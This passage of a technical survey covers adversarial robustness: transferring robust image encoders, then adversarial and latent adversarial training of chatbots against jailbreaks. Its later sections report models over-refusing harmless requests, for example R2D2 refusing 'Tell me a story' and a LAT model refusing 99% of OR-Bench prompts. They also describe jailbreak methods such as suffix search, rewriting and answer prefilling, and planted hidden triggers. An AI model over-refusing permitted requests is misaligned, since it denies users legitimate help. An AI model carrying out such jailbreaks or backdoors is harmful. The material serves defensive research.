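In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same order with a ResNet-50. After full adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256, accuracy under PGD was 31.8% when training started from random parameters, 39.9% from an ordinary encoder and 48.4% from a robust one. On CUB200, which has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the figures were 3.7%, 19.7% and 26.6%.

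With CIFAR-100 as the new task, encoders pretrained at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gave 24.8%, 25.8%, 23.5% and 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The largest radius was best, but the trend is too uneven to expect much from a small increase.

### Choose which parameters to train

Fine-tuning on unchanged images does not train the network to be robust, so any robustness it has afterwards comes from the encoder. The next table gives robust accuracy after both kinds of fine-tuning, starting from the robust Swin-B encoder.

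| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning | Caltech256, ordinary fine-tuning | Caltech256, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.9% | 59.1% | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Adapter | 4.3% | 55.7% | 3.9% | 52.7% |
| LoRA | 13.5% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 50.3% |
| Bias | 7.1% | 56.9% | 0.8% | 52.4% |
| VPT | 14.6% | 57.4% | 11.5% | 53.1% |
| Linear probing | 21.9% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 54.5% |

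Linear probing preserved the most robustness from the pretrained encoder in every case the study tested except ViT-B on CIFAR-10, where LoRA kept 21.6% and linear probing 19.9%. On Caltech256, training the linear head only on clean images gave 47.1% robustness, and adversarial training of the head added only 7 points.

Full fine-tuning can erase robustness because the ordinary loss is computed only on unperturbed images. If a non-robust feature helps classify them, training can change the encoder to use it. Nern and colleagues measured an encoder's sensitivity as the average length of the largest shift an attack can cause in its representation. For an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, ordinary full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised this score from 0.98 to 8.93.

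The loss of robustness depends on how many layers are retrained. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided robust CIFAR networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on unchanged images. Retraining only the final layers preserved robust accuracy or even raised it slightly, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

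However, freezing the encoder is not always safer. Nern and colleagues transferred two robust encoders to three tasks, all with ordinary training. The Intel Image dataset contains photographs of landscapes and buildings. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD.

| Encoder and test radius | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
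| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% | 94.2%, 3.9% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0%, 56.2% | 95.1%, 40.0% | 95.0%, 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% | 90.1%, 7.5% | 89.2%, 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% | 98.6%, 38.4% | 98.5%, 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% | 95.7%, 63.5% | 95.6%, 73.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% | 93.9%, 85.8% | 93.9%, 85.9% |

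Linear probing was the most robust method on every task with the CIFAR-100 encoder, but the least robust with the ImageNet encoder. With the ImageNet encoder, it had no robustness on Fashion-MNIST, even at a radius of 1/255. That encoder had been stable on ImageNet photographs, where its sensitivity score was 1.27. The score was 2.75 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. On those last two tasks, the frozen encoder was too unstable to make the classifier very robust, and full fine-tuning made the encoder more stable.

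Part of the problem was image size. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 pixels for the ImageNet encoder. Enlarging them only to 128 pixels lowered standard accuracy from 92% to 86% but raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%. At 64 pixels, standard accuracy was 64% and robust accuracy was 48%.

They also blurred CIFAR-100 images in steps, making them less and less like the encoder's pretraining images. The heaviest blur lowered a linear probe's standard accuracy by 3.4 points and its robust accuracy by 11.3, so a shift in the data can harm robustness far more than standard accuracy shows. A builder can get some warning before training anything by comparing the sensitivity score on the new images with the score on the pretraining images.

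Hua and colleagues offer another guide, which needs no attacks. They found that linear probing's accuracy relative to full fine-tuning in ordinary training correlates with its relative robust accuracy in adversarial training. The correlation was 0.90 over 51 models and five datasets, though that figure probably overstates the evidence, because each model appears in many of the compared pairs. With Swin-B on Caltech256, linear probing's standard accuracy after ordinary training was 3% lower than full fine-tuning's in relative terms (85.0% against 87.9%), and its robust accuracy after adversarial training was 11% higher. On CIFAR-10, it was 8% lower on the first measure and 37% lower on the second.

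### Choose ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning

An ordinary linear probe takes very little compute to train, because the encoder can process each training image once and the head then trains on the stored vectors. An adversarial probe trains just as few parameters, but every attack has to run through the whole encoder, so it saves much less time than you would expect from the number of parameters.

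When labelled images are scarce, training an ordinary head on a frozen robust encoder can work better than adversarial fine-tuning, and it takes less compute. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a robust ImageNet encoder and a few CIFAR-100 images per class. The frozen encoder with an ordinary head was more accurate on both unchanged and attacked images. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the frozen encoder gave 22.7% robust accuracy at 5/255, while adversarial training from scratch gave 53.1%.

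Penalizing large head weights is one way to restrain ordinary training, and it adds little computation. Nern and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the rise in loss under attack in five of their six pairs of encoder and task, and made no difference in the sixth. But smaller weights can reduce that rise without changing any predicted label, so the result does not prove that robust accuracy improved.

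Shafahi and colleagues let the encoder change but penalised it for moving away from the original robust encoder, $g_0$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2.$$

The results below are for an encoder moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, under PGD at 8/255:

| Penalty weight λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
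| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen encoder | 72.1% | 17.7% |

At $\lambda = 0.005$ the classifier gained 7 points of standard accuracy over the frozen encoder and kept its robustness. The penalty keeps the new encoder close to one that was already stable. It uses only unchanged images, so unlike FARE's loss, it does not directly stop the vectors of attacked images from drifting.

Liu and colleagues tried a similar penalty in adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither standard nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech256 it raised standard accuracy a little but lowered robust accuracy. They suggest that the penalty kept the encoder from adapting enough to the new task.

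**A better starting head.** Hua and colleagues propose a simple change to adversarial fine-tuning, called robust linear initialisation (RoLI):

1. Freeze the robust encoder and train a linear head on attacked images.
2. Use that head as the starting point, and set any added LoRA or adapter weights to zero so that they change nothing at first.
3. Continue adversarial fine-tuning with the chosen method.

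The gradient reaches the encoder through the head's weights. If those weights are random, the first updates adjust the encoder to suit an untrained head, which can distort robust features. Training the head before updating the encoder avoids this.

The averages below cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs, all with Swin-B and PGD at 8/255:

| Method | Standard, random head | Standard, RoLI | Robust, random head | Robust, RoLI |
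|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.3% | 84.0% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Adapter | 77.9% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 43.3% |
| LoRA | 77.7% | 81.4% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Bias | 79.1% | 81.1% | 43.7% | 44.2% |

RoLI raised standard accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points, averaged over the four methods. Most of the robust gain came from full fine-tuning, and much of that came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. An adversarial linear probe alone reached 45.5% there, with the same standard accuracy, so the later fine-tuning added almost nothing. Stanford Dogs also takes its images from ImageNet, so it is unusually easy for an ImageNet encoder. On CUB200, RoLI made the adapter, LoRA and bias methods 1.5 to 4.2 points less robust.

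Starting from an ordinary linear probe takes less time than RoLI and gives part of its benefit. For full fine-tuning on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 49.1% with a random head, 52.9% with an ordinary probe and 55.4% with RoLI.

TWINS, a method by Liu and colleagues, retains the means and standard deviations from pretraining in the batch-normalisation layers. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which therefore affects how far an attack can move a unit. A shift of 0.2 stays at 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1 but doubles to 0.4 when it is 0.5. TWINS passes half of each batch of attacked images through a copy of the network that keeps the pretraining statistics, and the other half through a copy that uses statistics from the new task. The two copies share all their weights outside the normalisation layers, and only the copy with the new task's statistics classifies images after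 training.

Compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised standard accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across five datasets and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2. Robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on Caltech256 and CUB200. TWINS also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 2.9 points to 0.5.

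**Separating the two losses.** Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli's *AutoLoRa* (2023) deals with the conflict between standard and robust training, which Waseda and colleagues also observed. It adds a low-rank branch to the encoder during fine-tuning. The loss on unchanged images trains the branch, and the adversarial loss trains the encoder itself, so the two losses no longer make conflicting updates to the same parameters.

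Across the same five datasets, AutoLoRa averaged 39.3% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, and TWINS combined with TRADES averaged 36.8%. Both used a ResNet-50, and their average standard accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. The figures come from separate papers, and a stronger attack than 10-step PGD could reverse the order.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) presents SAFT, a method that trains only a small share of the weights. To find the weights that matter most to adversarial training, SAFT runs one epoch of it and records the average size of each weight's gradient. It then trains the top 5% of the weights in the main layers and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 68% of the total gradient.

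The table compares three methods on a ViT-B under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Method | Share of parameters trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | TinyImageNet, standard | TinyImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 14.9% |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.5% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 4.9% |
| SAFT | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% | 54.4% | 14.3% |

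SAFT roughly matched the robustness of full fine-tuning but had lower standard accuracy. The choice of which weights to train mattered. Training a random 5% gave 11.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for SAFT. However, all the selections used the same training schedule, which may not have suited every one.

SAFT reduced peak memory use from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB, but each step took as long as in full fine-tuning because the method still computes every gradient. The pretrained encoders all started with 0% robust accuracy, so the experiments show how to add robustness to an ordinary encoder by training few weights. They do not test whether sparse updates would preserve an encoder's existing robustness.

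### Attack the encoder and head together

An attack on the encoder alone may find a large change in the representation that doesn't affect the predicted label, or miss a small change that does. The final test should therefore attack the whole classifier, using the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels, computed through both the head and the encoder.

Any resizing should also be part of the attacked system, as it is in both Hua et al. and Liu et al. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to 256 by 256 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of 64. An attack on the enlarged picture could change those 64 pixels separately, which an adversary who supplies the original picture cannot do.

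A complicated head can mask gradients. Shafahi and colleagues put heads of increasing depth on a frozen, ordinarily trained ImageNet encoder and trained them on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under PGD was 0% with no hidden layers and 6.6% with five. The deeper head fitted its training data so closely that the cross-entropy loss gave the attack almost no gradient. When the attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss instead, accuracy fell back to 0%. Classifiers on a robust encoder stayed robust under the same change of loss, so the head did not produce their robustness.

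The strength of the attack can even change which method looks best. These are the robust accuracies of Hua and colleagues' classifiers on Stanford Dogs, after adversarial fine-tuning from a random head:

| Method | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.8% | 20.1% | 42.5% |
| Adapter | 42.2% | 36.3% | 68.5% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 32.4% | 63.3% |
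| Bias | 42.8% | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| VPT | 43.1% | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Linear probing | 45.5% | 30.9% | 73.5% |

Linear probing ranked first under PGD at 8/255, but under AutoAttack at the same radius it fell by almost 15 points, to fifth place. It ranked first again at 4/255, the radius used to train the encoder. Hua and colleagues conclude that a linear probe mostly inherits the encoder's robustness, which is weak beyond the radius used in pretraining. Linear probing does not always lead even within that radius. On Caltech256 it scored 65.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255, a point behind the adapter method. Because its ranking at 8/255 changed so much between PGD and AutoAttack, their other comparisons of linear probing that use only PGD need some caution.

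### Standard accuracy on new tasks

A robust encoder might be useful even to someone who expects no attacks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust ImageNet encoders often reach higher standard accuracy on new tasks than ordinary ones, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself.

Shafahi and colleagues had found the opposite with frozen encoders. An ordinary ImageNet encoder gave 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100, while a robust one trained at 5/255 gave 88.3% and 68.9%. When encoders trained on CIFAR-100 were transferred to CIFAR-10, the gap was 11 points. These results show that the general finding has exceptions, but they do not refute it, because the tests cover few encoders and large radii.

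The radius experiment of Liu and colleagues suggests the opposite. As the pretraining radius rose from 1/255 to 8/255, standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 65.5% to 69.9%. However, they fine-tuned on attacked images, which favors an encoder that already resists attack. The best radius for ordinary fine-tuning may be much smaller. If only standard accuracy matters, the practical approach is to fit a linear head to both kinds of encoder and compare them on held-out images.

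### Which method to use

The table below is for classifiers that must withstand attacks. A task counts as similar if an ordinary linear probe comes within a few points of full fine-tuning in standard accuracy and the sensitivity score is not much higher on the new images than on the pretraining images. A small budget means too little computing power to attack every training image. If the budget is large but memory is limited, SAFT can replace full fine-tuning for an ordinary encoder, and LoRA or bias training can replace it for a robust encoder.

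| Encoder | New task | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Similar | Freeze the encoder and train a linear head on unchanged images | Train the head on attacked images, then adversarially fine-tune all parameters |
| Robust | Distant | Fine-tune on unchanged images with a penalty for leaving the original representation, and expect modest robustness | Adversarially fine-tune all parameters, starting from a trained head |
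| Ordinary | Similar | Replace it with a public robust encoder, because a new head cannot make it robust | Replace it if possible, and otherwise adversarially fine-tune all parameters |
| Ordinary | Distant | Replace it, and check the new encoder's sensitivity on the task's images | Replace it if possible, and otherwise adversarially fine-tune all parameters with as many labelled images as possible |

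## Adversarial training inside language models

Nearly all the attacks described so far alter pixel values, which can change by tiny amounts. Text can't be changed that finely, so researchers who train language models adversarially usually alter the vectors inside the model instead.

### Why gradient steps fail on text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A gradient step on the embedding of "good" gives a nearby vector that almost certainly belongs to no token. Rounding it to the nearest token usually gives "good" again, so the text doesn't change.

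An attacker can search over real tokens instead, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token addition to a prompt has about $10^{90}$ possible versions. A substitution can also change the correct answer, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out that it is hard to guarantee, without asking people, that a substitution preserves the correct answer, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

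Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so an attack on a chatbot counts as a success when it gets a harmful answer. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Tests measure the attack success rate, so lower is better. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a chatbot against jailbreaks made of real tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to build one adversarial prompt. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings need 20 passes.

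### Perturbing the embeddings

Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a text $x$. The min-max problem is then the same as for images, with embeddings in place of pixels:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, approximated the inner maximum with one gradient step of length $\varepsilon$. They also tried virtual adversarial training, which, like the second term of TRADES, needs no labels because it compares the model's outputs on perturbed and unperturbed text. Virtual adversarial training cut the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

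The radius limits the ℓ2 length of the change to the whole text. A model could make this limit meaningless by learning embeddings with very large values, so the method rescales them to have mean 0 and variance 1. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, so its embeddings have a total ℓ2 length of about 247. A radius of 5, which worked well, is about 2% of that.

FreeLB takes several PGD steps before each model update. At each step, the backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all $K$ steps and updates the model with the average, so it approximately minimises the average loss along the attack's path instead of the loss at its end. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it raised the score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and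 that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy on images, but here accuracy rose. This may be partly because the purpose was different. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius that gave the best accuracy on ordinary text, and they say their method is no longer a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. The benefit may also not justify the extra compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that on a small model FreeLB only matched a method that needs less compute, and dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model.

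### Do embedding attacks protect against real prompts?

Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding attacks to defend chatbots. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attacker looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely,

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

where the limit applies to each token's change $\delta_i$ separately. The model then learns to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the same change:

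$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big].$$

The attacker and the learner have different objectives, as in BETA. The radius is set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. The paper's list of settings gives values from 0.05 to 0.3, but its main text gives a maximum of 0.1.

This loss alone could teach a model to refuse everything. One version of the method, CAT, therefore mixes in ordinary training on harmless conversations. Another, CAPO, uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Both train LoRA adapters using ten attack steps. A CAT run took 234,000 passes and a CAPO run 552,960, compared with 165.6 million for R2D2. CAT needed roughly 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 partly because it attacked only about a tenth as many examples.

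The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and for two models with 7 billion. MMLU is a general-knowledge test. The "token search" attack uses gradients to look for harmful suffixes, and the "rewriting" attack uses another language model to rephrase the request repeatedly.

| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Token search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
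| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

(The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% in the last cell.)

Training on embeddings protected the models against suffixes made of real tokens. Protection against rewriting was much less consistent, and CAT gave Phi-3-Mini none. Each attack used only 40 harmful requests, so even zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. In a control run with the same preference loss but no attacks during training, the success rate of token search on Phi-3-Mini and Gemma, a smaller model, changed by only 2.5 points, which supports the claim that the training attacks matter.

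It isn't obvious why this protection should carry over. The embedding adversary of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues covers only token substitutions whose embeddings lie within the radius, although they call it strictly stronger than an adversary that edits text. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and the radius is 0.1, the perturbation set contains no real substitution. A suffix adds tokens instead of moving existing ones, so it lies outside the set whatever the radius. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the connection mathematically in a simplified linear model, but the evidence for actual chatbots is still experimental.

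### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change deeper in the network. Let $g$ be the layers up to a chosen point and $h$ the rest. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(g(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

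Deeper layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. Casper and colleagues hope that a small change there can trigger a failure even when nobody has found an input that causes it. In their ImageNet tests, LAT gave a better balance between accuracy on unchanged images and accuracy under 18 attacks not used in training than training with pixel attacks did.

The perturbation radius has no natural meaning for activations. In an image, a limit of 8/255 caps how far a pixel's colour values can shift, but a limit on activations is in units that the network happened to learn, and some activations vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distances to allow for this and saw no clear difference. They acknowledge that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret and that they have no principled way to choose it.

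A permitted activation may also correspond to no real text. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, and each gives one set of activations, while the ball around any of them contains infinitely many vectors. Most of the perturbation set therefore can't be produced by any text a user could enter. This may waste some of the training, but it could also let LAT cover failures that a search over inputs would miss. Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range in the current batch to keep them from becoming too unrealistic.

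The same study also planted hidden triggers in Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to remove them without using the triggers in training. Some settings of LAT and of embedding-level training strengthened the triggers instead. On one of the two datasets, embedding-level training removed them better than LAT did.

### A perturbed representation is not a stable one

LAT differs from methods that train a robust encoder, although they are easy to confuse. FARE, for example, changes the input and penalises the encoder if its output vector moves. LAT changes the vector after the encoder has produced it and penalises only a bad final output, so its formula has no term that rewards the encoder for giving similar inputs similar vectors.

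The earlier encoder $g(x) = (x_1, 100x_2)$, whose head uses only the sign of the first output, shows the difference. If the first output is 1 or −1, a latent attack that changes the outputs by up to 0.2 cannot flip its sign, so the classifier withstands the attack. But changing the input by 0.2 can move the second output by 20. Multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 would weaken the latent attack further, yet the same input change would move the representation 1,000 times as far. Rescaled embeddings prevent a model from weakening the attack this way at the first layer.

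Training on perturbed embeddings can make a model's loss more sensitive to small embedding changes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured the largest rise in loss that such changes could cause in RoBERTa-large. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary training, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.0001 after FreeLB training. PGD training reduced the median rise on the other two tasks they tested.

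### LAT against jailbreaks

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a particular harmful answer to aim for, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. They perturbed four layers at once and chose each layer's ℓ2 limit by trying several values.

Llama-3-8B was trained on harmful requests generated by another model, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. An additional loss term kept its answers to harmless conversations close to the original model's. The table compares ordinary refusal training with a version that adds both embedding and latent attacks.

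| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Rewriting succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Training compute | – | 1 | 9 |

The combined method was the most robust in every row and lost 2.5 points on MMLU. Refusal training alone accounts for much of the gain, though rewriting attacks succeeded more often with it. The Llama-3 test has no run with embedding attacks alone, so it can't show how much the latent attacks added. An automated grader judged the answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

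On the older Llama-2-7B, the combined method was about as robust as R2D2 and needed over 700 times fewer passes. It used about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which are a better guide to what a developer would pay.

The training did not remove everything it targeted. Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to help a model unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Retraining on two examples closed 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 74.7% without LAT. They also found ways to jailbreak the defended Llama-3 by hand.

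### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training can make a chatbot wrongly refuse requests, much as it can lower a classifier's standard accuracy. Common benchmarks can miss these refusals because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. The R2D2 model did well on MMLU without the template. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

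Xhonneux and colleagues traced many refusals to the wording of the training data, in which harmful requests tend to be commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely. It also refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered it when it was reworded. It had apparently learned to recognise a style of sentence as well as harmful content, which made it less useful and less safe.

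*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) later tested LAT on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, and found a much worse result than the 99.8% in the table. The LAT model refused 99% of the prompts, while a model trained with the paper's own method refused 66%. The two LAT results don't contradict each other, because OR-Bench collects prompts that well-known models wrongly refuse, while the earlier test used less borderline requests. The later test comes from the developers of a rival method and relies on a language model as judge. Working out how much of the 99% LAT caused would also require a comparison with the same model before LAT. Even so, the earlier claim of minimal side effects doesn't extend to borderline requests.

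### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods are designed to cover a wider range of attacks in training. MixAT (2025) combines embedding attacks with some real-token attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT as more robust than training on embedding attacks alone, with a running time close to that of CAT and CAPO.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that LAT trains on too few kinds of harmful behaviour, because each attack aims for a fixed answer or switches off refusal. Their attacker has no target answer. It chooses several changes to an early layer and records the average shift each causes in a later layer. These shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the attacker maximises its nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$, the sum of its singular values. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 1.41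 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so maximising the norm favours changes with different effects. The model then learns to refuse under all of these changes.

Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks than earlier LAT methods, without excessive refusals on OR-Bench. If other groups confirm this, near-total refusal is a fault of particular versions of LAT rather than an unavoidable effect of the method. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about whether the gains would hold in the largest chatbots.
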